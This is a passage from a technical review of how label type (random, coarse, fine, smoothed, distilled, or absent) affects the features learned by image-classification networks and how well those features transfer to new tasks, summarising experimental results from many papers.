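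Because of this alignment, networks that first trained on randomly labelled pictures often learned a second set of pictures faster than networks starting from scratch. Maennel and colleagues reproduced the benefit without any labels, by calculating starting weights for three convolutional layers directly from the images. After 100 training steps on true labels, a small network with these weights got 40 per cent of test pictures right, compared with 31 per cent for one with ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps the gap had narrowed, to 56 per cent against 53. So some of what people find in a classifier's early layers would be there whatever the labels were.

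In some settings, though, training on random labels made the later layers so specialized that many of their units stopped responding to new pictures, and subsequent learning became slower.

### Random labels with altered pictures

Developers usually train on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each photograph. Zhang and colleagues and Maennel and colleagues left this step out when they trained on random labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) included it, and also blended pairs of pictures and their labels. The researchers then froze a ResNet-18 and classified each test picture by the true classes of the 20 training pictures with the most similar representations.

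| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels, altered pictures | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels, altered pictures | 91.3% |

Training on random labels alone destroyed most of the untrained network's useful structure. When the pictures were also altered, training on random labels produced features nearly as good as those from true labels and unaltered pictures.

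This happens because the labels are no longer completely random. All the altered copies of one cow photograph carry the same label, and there are far too many possible copies to memorize. The network therefore has to find what the copies have in common, which is also how many self-supervised methods work. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that only the last few layers memorized the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes something similar in networks trained on shuffled labels, where a probe on certain layers could recognize the true classes better than the network's output did.

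Many of the good features in a label-trained classifier may come from cropping and flipping the pictures rather than from the labels. In the table, replacing random labels with true ones raises accuracy from 76.2 to 91.3 per cent when the pictures are altered, and from 12.4 to 83.6 per cent when they are not.

### Eight broad classes

A coarse label is true but vague, such as "animal" for a cow. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested how vague the labels can be before the features suffer. They made the labels automatically:

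1. They passed about 1.26 million ImageNet pictures through a trained source network, such as CLIP, and recorded its representations.
2. They calculated the principal components of these representations.
3. They split the pictures at the median of the first component, giving a 1 to the half above it and a 0 to the half below. They did the same for each further component.
4. They combined the digits into a class. One component gives two classes, three give eight, and six give 64.
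5. They trained new networks from random weights to predict the class.

A picture above the median on the first and third components but not on the second has the code 101. CLIP's first component mainly separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and its second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

With eight classes, each label carries at most three bits, compared with about ten for the usual 1,000 classes. These labels would take up about 380 kilobytes for the roughly one million training pictures. They can also fix at most seven directions in the final representation.

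Most of the networks resembled AlexNet, and Mehta and Bonner trained the same design on the original 1,000 classes for comparison. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes fit the brain data as well as the 1,000-class network or better.

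The eight-class network agreed with human judgements of which objects are alike more closely than the 1,000-class network did. The judgements came from about 12,000 people, who saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, making some 4.7 million choices that covered 1,854 kinds of object. Taken one by, one, 82 per cent of the objects showed this closer agreement. The eight-class network also agreed with people more closely than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP, which had supplied the eight-class labels. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer also did better with coarse labels than with 1,000 classes.

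Mehta and Bonner then used only ten pictures from each ImageNet category, about 1 per cent of the training set. Networks trained on coarse labels for these 10,000 pictures still agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network trained on all the pictures. At three bits each, the eight-class labels would take less than four kilobytes. This is evidence against the idea that so few bits can only produce crude features, although there was only one training run for each number of classes.

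Training on coarse labels changes how a network's representation is arranged and doesn't just remove fine detail. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the 1,000-class network's representation to its leading components, its agreement with the brain and with people was still lower than that of a coarse-trained network.

Coarse labels may not have added much to the content of the representation. In another test, Mehta and Bonner fitted a linear formula that reweighted each network's features to predict brain activity. Networks trained on eight classes then approached the level of those trained on 1,000, but it took about 32 classes to match it. An advantage that disappears once the features can be reweighted probably came from how the representation was arranged, not from the information that could be read from it.

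### How much the labels owe to CLIP

A label derived from CLIP may be only three bits long, but it comes from a network that has already learned a great deal about the visual world. The new network might therefore be learning from CLIP through these labels. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the number of bits limits the information in a label, but not the knowledge used to produce it.

When Mehta and Bonner derived coarse labels from raw pixels, so that the classes reflected properties such as brightness and colour, networks trained on those labels matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. How well a network trained on coarse labels matches these areas therefore depends on where the classes come from, but this result doesn't show that they have to come from a trained network.

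The best answer to the objection is a set of eight classes made by hand. Mehta and Bonner defined the classes by combining three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model first sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories by these distinctions, and the researchers corrected its work. A network trained on the eight classes matched the 1,000-class network in agreement with the human visual cortex and exceeded it in agreement with human judgements. It fell slightly short of the network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes on both measures.

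In this control, every picture in an ImageNet category received the same handmade label, so the handmade labels contain no information about a picture that the 1,000-class labels lack. CLIP-derived labels can contain more, since they can put two husky photographs into different classes. The improvement from handmade labels must therefore come from grouping the categories, not from extra information about individual pictures. Classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, led to a similar result. A network trained on ten of them did better than the 1,000-class network on human judgements, but it took 57 to do better on visual cortex.

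Even with this control, the labels contain human knowledge. People had already sorted the photographs into categories, and Mehta and Bonner chose the three distinctions because earlier research had found that they organize the higher visual areas of the brain. Choosing classes this way makes the network's resemblance to the visual cortex less surprising. So the experiment shows that a few well-chosen distinctions are enough to train such features, but not how a learner could arrive at those distinctions by itself.

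### Fine labels and rare features

Other researchers have found that networks learn less from coarse labels than from fine ones. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, explain this with a model in which every picture has two kinds of feature. Common features appear throughout a broad class, as a certain ear shape might in dogs. Rare features, such as a poodle's curls, belong to one subclass.

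Suppose dogs come in ten equally common breeds, and only poodles have curls. If every dog has the label "dog", training strengthens the ear detector on every dog picture but the curl detector on only one in ten. By the time the ears contribute 5 to the log-odds of "dog", the curls contribute only 0.5. The network is then right nearly every time, so it learns little more. If it is later given a close-up of a poodle's coat, with no ears visible and a background pattern that contributes 1 towards "cat", the log-odds of "dog" are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the network classifies the picture as "cat".

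If the label is "poodle" instead, both features appear in every picture with that label and grow at the same rate, so each might contribute 2.75. The close-up then has log-odds of 2.75 − 1 = 1.75, and the network correctly recognizes a dog. This is much like gradient starvation, except that the finer label makes the weaker cue as frequent as the stronger one within its class.

Hong and colleagues prove a general version. After training on coarse labels, the network classifies typical pictures well but keeps making mistakes on pictures without the common feature, even after very long training. After training on fine labels, it makes almost no mistakes on either kind. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and separate units for each class, and a training set that contains only typical pictures. They say this exaggerates the effect.

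Their main experiment used ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet with over 12 million pictures and 21,843 labels. They merged the labels step by step using WordNet and trained a vision transformer on each resulting set of labels. They tested how well each network could learn the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, either with a linear probe on the frozen network or by training all the layers further.

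| Classes in the first training | Linear probe | All layers trained further |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 519 | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 160 | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| 38 | 57.4% | 72.8% |

Fine labels clearly helped, and more pictures didn't make up for coarse ones. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the work, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) report that first training on ImageNet21k with about 1,000 classes gave hardly better results than training on ordinary ImageNet alone, which has about a tenth as many pictures. Part of the advantage of the finest labels may come from overlap, since they include nearly all of the 1,000 classes in the test.

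The last row is also evidence against a literal reading of the theorem. If the frozen network had kept only each picture's label, one of 38 classes, a probe could have identified at most 38 of 1,000 equally common classes, for an accuracy of 3.8 per cent. The probe reached 57.4 per cent, so the network had evidently kept many distinctions that were not in its labels.

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, had already found this with AlexNet. They merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127, trained the network on those, and then trained it further on two other tasks, finding objects and naming scenes. The network scored 58.3 at finding objects after training on 1,000 classes, 55.5 after 127, and 41.3 when it started from random weights. The scores for naming scenes were 52.2, 48.7 and 35.7. The coarse labels provided roughly four-fifths of the benefit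 of the fine ones. When Huh and colleagues used each picture's nearest neighbours in the representation to identify its fine class, the 127-class network was only about 15 per cent less accurate than a network trained on the fine classes, though it had never learned them.

Adding classes helps only if the extra distinctions are meaningful. Hong and colleagues also used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things in 11 broad groups. A ResNet-34 trained only on the 11 groups misclassified 5.25 per cent of test pictures. Training first on 1,103 biological classes lowered the error to 4.79 per cent, and increasing the number to 6,485 brought no further gain. Training first on randomly assigned class labels raised the error above 6 per cent.

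They also made classes by grouping pictures with similar CLIP representations, but this lowered the error only to 5.14 per cent at best. The biological classes, which came from human experts, were more useful. This is some further evidence that CLIP's knowledge doesn't improve every set of labels, although the experiment measured accuracy, not agreement with people.

### Human similarity and fine distinctions

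Mehta and Bonner found that training on eight classes can be better than training on 1,000, while Hong and colleagues found that training on 38 is much worse than training on 21,843. Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things.

Most people would say that a husky and a malamute are alike, that a lorry and a van are alike, and that the dogs are very different from the vehicles. A network could give both dogs the same representation and both vehicles another, far from the first. Its distances would match people's judgments of similarity well, but no probe could tell the husky from the malamute. A second network could put all four objects at equal distances from each other. A probe could tell any of them apart, but the distances wouldn't show that a husky is more like a malamute than like a lorry.

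Training on 1,000 classes pushes a network towards the second arrangement, with neural collapse as the extreme case, while training on eight classes pushes it towards the first. This may be why the eight-class network agreed so well with people. It also fits Mehta and Bonner's plots, in which animals, food and vehicles formed clearer groups in the eight-class network than in the 1,000-class network.

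Huh and colleagues found a related limit to fine labels. A network trained on 1,000 classes tended to confuse members of the same broad group when they looked alike, in groups such as mammals, birds and fruit, but not when they looked very different, in groups such as tools and home appliances. Separate labels for hammers and screwdrivers don't train a network to represent the two similarly, as a broad label covering both would.

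Real networks trained on coarse labels are less extreme than the first network in the example. Hong's probe, Huh's nearest neighbours and the probe on Nissani's odd/even network all revealed fine distinctions that the labels had not required. Still, training on a few broad classes is a poor way to learn such distinctions. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports that training on 11 broad ImageNet classes was worse for recognizing the 1,000 classes than a self-supervised method that learned to tell individual pictures apart. Combining the two worked better than self-supervision alone, raising the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same fine class from 42.8 to 51.4 per cent. The broad labels apparently helped organize the details that the network had learned from the self-supervised task.

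Mehta and Bonner accept that recognizing fine categories takes more than a few broad distinctions. They report how accurately their networks classified images into the broad classes, but not how accurately a probe could identify the 1,000 fine classes from the networks' representations. Without that second measurement, the eight-class networks can't be compared directly with Hong's.

Fine labels can help even with a coarse question. Hong and colleagues trained a transformer to predict whether an ImageNet21k picture showed a living thing, and it was wrong 7.90 per cent of the time. When it first learned all 21,843 labels, the error rate fell to 6.56 per cent. When a task needs distinctions that the labels missed, having the right pictures may not be enough. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that training on ImageNet brought little gain in accuracy on a collection of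 196 car models. ImageNet contains more car pictures than that collection does, but its labels divide them into only ten classes.

### Graded labels

With an ordinary label, every wrong answer counts as equally wrong, so calling a cow a horse is as bad as calling it a freight car. Two common methods replace this hard label with one that gives some probability to the other classes, and they have nearly opposite effects on the features the network learns.

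Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and divides it equally among all the classes. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for a cow becomes 0.933 for "cow" and 0.033 each for "horse" and "freight car". The loss is lowest when the cow score exceeds each of the others by log(0.933/0.033), or about 3.3, whereas with a hard label a larger difference always lowers the loss. But the target is the same for every cow, even one that looks like a horse.

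Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing packs the training pictures of each class into a tight cluster. The network's scores then lose information about how individual pictures resemble other classes. This doesn't harm accuracy on the original task, and smoothing often improves it. Similarly, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that some regularizers (the family of methods that includes smoothing) raise accuracy on ImageNet but make the features of the last hidden layer much less useful for other tasks.

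Distillation supplies the information that smoothing removes. A trained network, the teacher, gives its probabilities for each picture, and a new network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Suppose the teacher scores a picture 6 for cow, 3 for horse and 0 for freight car. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. Researchers often first divide the scores by a number called the temperature to raise the smaller probabilities. With a temperature of 3, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student learns from this one picture that the cow looks more like a horse than like a freight car.

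The recovery theorems depend on graded probabilities like these, which an ordinary training set rarely provides. Distillation estimates them for every picture, although the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. Mehta and Bonner's method is related to distillation, but it discards the graded values and keeps only whether a picture falls above or below each median.

Müller and colleagues found that distillation is much less effective when the teacher is trained with label smoothing, as one would expect if its scores no longer reflect which classes resemble each other. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues that smoothing does not always harm distillation. It confirms that smoothing tightens the clusters, but finds that it also moves similar classes further apart, which can make them easier to distinguish. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge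 Distillation Compatibility* (2022) finds that, at high temperatures, a smoothed teacher causes the student's representations of a class to spread towards similar classes.

Label smoothing may also have affected Mehta and Bonner's comparison, because they used it, at 0.1, for all the networks they trained. In the 1,000-class network, the smoothed target for a husky image gives "malamute" and "freight car" the same small probability, which could have lowered that network's agreement with human judgements. With eight classes, the two breeds would usually share a label, so smoothing would do little to separate them. Smoothing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the ready-made networks, which had other training recipes, also matched human judgements less well than the eight-class network did. Retraining the 1,000-class network without smoothing would show how much of the difference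 remains.

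## How well the learned features serve new tasks

Label smoothing can improve a network's performance on its own classes while making its features less useful for others. Researchers measure how well features serve new tasks with a transfer test, in which a network trained on one task is applied to a different one. This is harder than refitting a readout on Waterbirds, where the classes stayed the same. Transfer also matters in practice, because few people who need a classifier have a million labelled photographs to train one from scratch.

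### Three versions of the transfer test

Suppose a botanist has 2,040 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the size of one standard test collection, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. There are three things to try:

1. Freeze the network, discard its readout and fit a linear probe to the flowers. High accuracy shows that the final representation already separates the flowers in a simple way. Low accuracy doesn't show that the network has no useful features, because an earlier layer may carry information that the last one has lost.
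2. Fit a new readout and let all the weights go on changing, which researchers call fine-tuning. This shows whether the ImageNet weights are a good starting point. It is a poor test of the final representation, because training can rebuild it.
3. Train the same architecture on the flowers from random weights. Nothing transfers here, but without this baseline the botanist can't tell how much of the fine-tuned network's accuracy came from ImageNet.

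### General early layers and specialized late ones

By 2014 researchers knew that features learned on ImageNet were useful for other tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* recounts that simple classifiers trained on the frozen features could outperform methods based on hand-designed features, even on tasks very different from ImageNet classification.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured layer by layer how well features transfer to a new task. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new later layers on B. If the copied features were general, this network should be as accurate as one trained entirely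 on B, which got 62.5 per cent of test pictures right.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The third caused a slight loss, and layers four to seven caused a larger one. Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which they copied and froze layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy fell again, especially when they cut the network after the fourth or fifth layer, even though the frozen features came from the same task. They concluded that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in a way that the retrained layers could not relearn. This effect caused most of the loss in layers three to five, and specialization was the main cause only in layers six and seven. Poor transfer from a frozen middle layer therefore isn't enough to show that its features are narrow.

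Fine-tuning turned the loss into a gain. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained fully on B beat those trained only on B by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks that started with layers from B and trained for just as long did not improve in the same way.

The random split made transfer fairly easy, because each half contained six or seven members of the cat family. When the researchers put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the features transferred less well, though they could still be better than random features.

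### Do better classifiers have better features?

If getting labels right requires general features, the most accurate classifiers should transfer best. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* tested this with 16 convolutional networks, trained with the same settings, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent. The 12 new tasks included naming foods, birds, aircraft, textures and scenes. ImageNet accuracy correlated with average accuracy on the new tasks at 0.99 when the features were frozen and 0.96 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and task.

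Architecture explains part of this result, so it supports the hopeful view of labels less strongly than it appears to. On the five tasks with more than 10,000 training pictures, an architecture's ImageNet accuracy also had a correlation of 0.86 with its accuracy when trained from scratch, without ImageNet. Some architectures learn better whatever pictures they are trained on. Since all 16 networks learned the same labels, the correlation doesn't show that fitting those labels more closely improves the features.

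The correlation for frozen features almost disappeared when the researchers used publicly available versions of the networks, which had different training recipes. The cause was a handful of settings, including label smoothing and dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but for frozen features they mattered about as much as replacing the worst of the 16 architectures with the best.

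The benefit of ImageNet training also varied widely between tasks. ImageNet's labels for cars are coarse, and the best network on the car collection reached 93.3 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent when trained from scratch. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0 and 88.8 per cent. A network can therefore be highly accurate after fine-tuning even if training on the original labels contributed almost nothing.

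### Sharper classes, poorer transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, looked for what those settings have in common. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, and measured how sharply the final representation separated the classes:

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

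The distances depend on the angles between representations. If two pictures of the same class are on average 0.2 apart and two pictures drawn from any classes are 0.8 apart, R² is 0.75. If every picture in a class had the same representation, R² would be 1. The table gives results for five of the losses, with accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation (R²) | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned | Pets, frozen |
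|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax (scores depend on angles only) | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 84.7 |

Of the nine losses compared, ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the most transferable frozen features. Losses that separated the classes more tended to produce features that transferred less well on average (rank correlation −0.93). The penalty on large scores is much the same as the one Pezeshki and colleagues used against gradient starvation, so a penalty meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts may also make frozen features less useful for other tasks.

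Fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences on cars. This makes sense because the losses produced similar representations in the first two-thirds of the network and different ones only in the last third, which fine-tuning changes most. The early and middle layers of the networks in the bottom row were about as good a starting point for learning about cars as those of the other networks.

Greater separation between classes can worsen transfer without improving classification. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by varying the temperature in cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9 to 77.6 per cent but lowered accuracy on cars with frozen features from 62.9 to 45.1 per cent. When they raised it further to 0.08, separation kept increasing and accuracy on cars fell to 25.7 per cent, but ImageNet accuracy did not improve. Varying the training pictures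 more, by contrast, improved ImageNet accuracy without much change in separation.

The pets collection is an exception. Features separated slightly more sharply than those from cross-entropy worked best there, and 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Sharply separated features also did best, and those from ordinary cross-entropy did worst, when the researchers relearned ImageNet's own 1,000 classes from only 40,000 pictures. Tight clusters help when the new task uses the same classes, but they make it harder to divide a class further.

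### Keeping some variation within a class

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, studied a type of training in which they could adjust this variation directly. Contrastive training gives each picture a partner and makes their representations alike while pushing other pictures away. If u is the picture's representation and v is its partner's, the loss is

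−log( e^(u·v/τ) / sum of e^(u·w/τ) over all representations w )

where u·v is high when the two point the same way, and τ is the temperature. With labels, the partner is a different photograph of the same class. Without labels, it is another altered copy of the same photograph. The researchers mixed the two losses, giving the self-supervised one a weight α between 0 and 1 and the label-based one the rest.

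With the length of every representation fixed at 1, the variance within classes and the variance between class averages can add up to at most 1, so increasing one eventually reduces the other.

Giving up some separation between the original classes can make features much more useful for a new task. Suppose the original task is to tell sports cars from vans, and the new task is to tell apart two models within each class. One direction separates the classes, and a second separates the models. Without noise, a picture's position is ±m in the first direction and ±d in the second, with m² + d² = 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is then added in each direction. If d is 0.1, m is 0.995, and a probe almost never confuses the classes but mistakes one model for the other 31 per cent of the time. If d is 0.6, m falls to 0.8. The probe still almost never confuses the classes, and its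 error on models falls to about 0.1 per cent.

The theory also predicts how much self-supervision the mixture needs to prevent collapse. With ten classes, many photographs per class and a temperature of 0.5, the lowest-loss representations collapse to one point per class unless α is above about 0.55. At a temperature of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.80.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted linear probes for 11 other tasks.

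| Weight of the self-supervised loss (α) | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on 11 tasks | Foods | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 0.014 | 68.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% | 62.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 (no labels) | 0.830 | 63.1% | 62.0% | 46.2% |

Features learned with moderate variation transferred best on average, but they beat features learned from labels alone by only about one point. In a smaller experiment that trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, variation of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 worked best, so no single amount is ideal.

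Collapse may seem to do little harm here because Lee and colleagues measured it in a different layer from the one they probed. They trained the network with a projector, a small extra network attached after the main one, and measured variation in the projector's output. Then they removed the projector and fitted the probes to the layer before it, which may have kept far more detail than the projector's output, where the variance was 0.014.

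Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, placed a projector between the main network, or encoder, and the readout. They added a penalty in the encoder that pushes each picture's representation away from its nearest neighbour, and fixed the projector's weights in a symmetrical pattern meant to encourage neural collapse. After training on ImageNet-100, they compared the encoder and projector by fitting probes to each for eight new collections of pictures. The table gives the average error in per cent.

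| Architecture | Ordinary network | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 (convolutional) | 49.5 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-T (a small transformer) | 52.7 | 52.6 | 63.5 |

The projector, which was more collapsed, transferred much worse than the encoder in every case. But it also comes later in the network, where features tend to be more specialized anyway, and its weights were fixed during training.

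The encoder's advantage over an ordinary network is less consistent, and for the transformer it almost disappears. Much of the gain for VGG17 came from replacing batch normalization, which rescales the network's activity using statistics from many pictures at once, with a method that treats each picture separately. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalization but used the rest of their method, the encoder's error was 52.0 per cent, no better than the ordinary network's. The replacement also reduced collapse in the encoder, which may be part of why it helped.

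Collapse did make unfamiliar pictures easier to reject. The researchers set a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of pictures from the training classes. At that threshold, the system also accepted 87.6 per cent of pictures from other collections when it used VGG17's encoder, but only 65.1 per cent when it used the projector. A developer who wants a classifier to detect when a photograph shows none of its classes might reasonably prefer the tight clusters that collapse produces.

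### Variation that doesn't blur the classes

The total amount of variation within a class is a crude measure, because the direction matters as well. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, draw a line between the averages of two classes and consider only the variation along it. Their measure is

Ṽ = (variance of a class along the line) / (distance between the two averages)²

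If a classifier uses the exact averages of both classes and assigns each picture to the nearer one, it mistakes a picture of this class for the other with a probability of at most 4Ṽ. If the averages are 4 apart and the variance along the line between them is 0.25, then Ṽ is 0.25/4², or about 0.016, and the error is at most about 6 per cent. Adding a variance of 100 in directions at right angles to the line would not change this bound.

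Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four self-supervised methods on a small version of ImageNet. Variation along the lines between classes, measured by Ṽ, fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while variation in other directions remained large. On artificial images, the directions for colour, background, shape and size became nearly perpendicular to each other, so one representation could serve four tasks with little interference.

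Label training could in principle produce the same arrangement. In Zhou and Klindt's theorem, the remainder ν can vary in directions that don't affect the readout, without raising the loss. The most interesting evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from *BIOCLIP 2*, by Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025). They trained a transformer on 214 million pictures of living things from about 952,000 taxonomic groups. Each label was text that could include the organism's place in the biological hierarchy, its scientific name and its common name, so related species had partly similar labels. Training matched each picture to its text, much as CLIP does.

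As the researchers increased the training set from 1 million pictures to 214 million, classifiers fitted to the frozen features got better at telling juvenile animals from adults and males from females, even though the labels don't mention age or sex. They also got better at recognizing a species despite these differences, for example in adults after learning it from juveniles. Both abilities can improve together because the differences within a species came to lie almost at right angles to the differences between species.

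Gu and colleagues prove that once species are well separated, variation in these perpendicular directions doesn't interfere with the contrastive loss. This explains why training permits such variation, but not why it becomes clearer with more data. One likely reason is that a larger collection of pictures shows more ages and both sexes of more species.

The evidence is mixed on whether the biological hierarchy in the labels explains BioCLIP 2's results. When the researchers used only scientific names in a test on about 10 million pictures, accuracy on a task about fish habitats fell by 1.3 points, but training still separated the variation within species. A network trained with cross-entropy on ordinary labels did worse on every test. Ordinary labels may erase useful variation, or the result may reflect the difficulty of training a readout with hundreds of thousands of classes, which the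 researchers also mention. BioCLIP 2 also had other sources of information. It started from a network already trained on captioned pictures from the web, and its training included 26 million more of these.

### Labels compared with self-supervised training

A fair comparison between training signals needs the same pictures, the same architecture and similar alterations of the pictures. The first and last rows of Lee and colleagues' table come closer to this than most comparisons, because both use ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 and the same form of loss. The network trained with labels scored five points higher on average. Its lead was 16 points on dog breeds and 11 on pets, which ImageNet's classes cover well. The two networks were almost equal on textures and indoor scenes, and the one trained without labels was four points ahead on foods. So labels help most where the new task resembles the old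 one, and they aren't always better even when both networks train on the same pictures.

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, either with labels or with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same photograph. They then compared the networks' layers using a measure much like representational similarity analysis.

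SimCLR and the label-trained network had similar representations through the middle layers, but these diverged rapidly in the last few. There, SimCLR represented altered copies of a picture more and more alike, while the label-trained network increasingly grouped pictures by class. Probes for the ten classes still became more accurate with depth in both networks. Learning to match altered copies had also helped SimCLR separate the classes, while the label-trained network remained sensitive to alterations.

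SimCLR also trained for longer than the label-trained network (1,300 passes through the data, compared with 300) and with stronger alterations to the images. Either difference could have contributed to the split in the last layers. The agreement in the middle layers is more convincing, because these differences should have made the networks less alike. It fits what Kornblith and colleagues found when they changed only the loss, and it suggests that much of what a classifier learns in its middle layers doesn't depend on having labels.

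This doesn't hold for every way of training without labels. *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers* (2022) found that networks trained to reconstruct pictures had very different representations from networks trained to match altered copies of the same picture.

On ImageNet's own classes, self-supervised training has largely caught up with training on labels, helped by bigger networks. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports that a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels reached 77.1 per cent with a linear probe, and that a larger convolutional network reached 78.5 per cent. Kornblith and colleagues' ordinary label-trained ResNet-50 had reached 77.0 per cent with about a twelfth as many weights as that transformer. The best label-trained network in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* had reached 80.8 per cent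 in 2018. In these results, training on labels therefore still leads at naming the labelled classes, but it is hard to say how large the lead would be with matched architectures.

Larger collections favor training without labels, since unlabeled pictures are much easier to get. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) trained networks without labels on up to 100 million pictures. These networks largely matched or beat label-trained ones at finding objects, working out which way surfaces face, and navigating by sight. But the researchers concluded that the self-supervised methods of the time did not seem to learn effective high-level concepts.

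More recently, *BIOCLIP 2* tested frozen features on five biological tasks other than naming familiar species, such as identifying habitats and plant diseases. A network trained on ImageNet21k's labels averaged 39.6 per cent, behind CLIP at 42.7, SigLIP at 45.8 and the self-supervised DINOv2 at 47.3. The order varied between tasks, and the label-trained network beat DINOv2 at predicting animals' traits. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million pictures, roughly ten times as many as ImageNet21k contains, and CLIP on far more. As in the earlier comparison, the averages therefore don't isolate the effect of training on labels, though they can help a biologist choose which network to try first.

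### Captions as a training signal

A caption for a photo of a cow can mention the meadow, the weather and what the cow is doing, so it might be expected to teach a model more than the label "cow". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, seemed to support this. Linear probes on CLIP's features outperformed those on the features of the best publicly available ImageNet model. But CLIP had also trained on 400 million captioned pictures, more than 300 times the number in ImageNet's usual training set.

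*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) describes an earlier study in which researchers trained CLIP and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs from the website Flickr. They found the two about equally robust when conditions changed and concluded that the choice of pictures mattered more than the use of language. The later paper compared captions with self-supervised training and found that the benefit of captions depended on their quality and number.

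*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison with much larger networks, training CLIP and self-supervised models on the same web pictures. The self-supervised models gained more from extra data and size, and were still improving at 7 billion weights. They matched CLIP on a wide range of tasks, including answering questions about pictures, where people had often attributed CLIP's lead to language. The study did not include a label-trained network, but it shows that a model can learn features of this quality without labels or captions.

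### Segmentation and depth

Most of the tests so far require one answer per picture. Dense tasks require an answer for every part of it. Segmentation assigns each part to an object or a surface, and depth estimation gives the distance to each part. A class label describes the whole picture, so training on labels doesn't directly teach a network to keep precise information about where things are.

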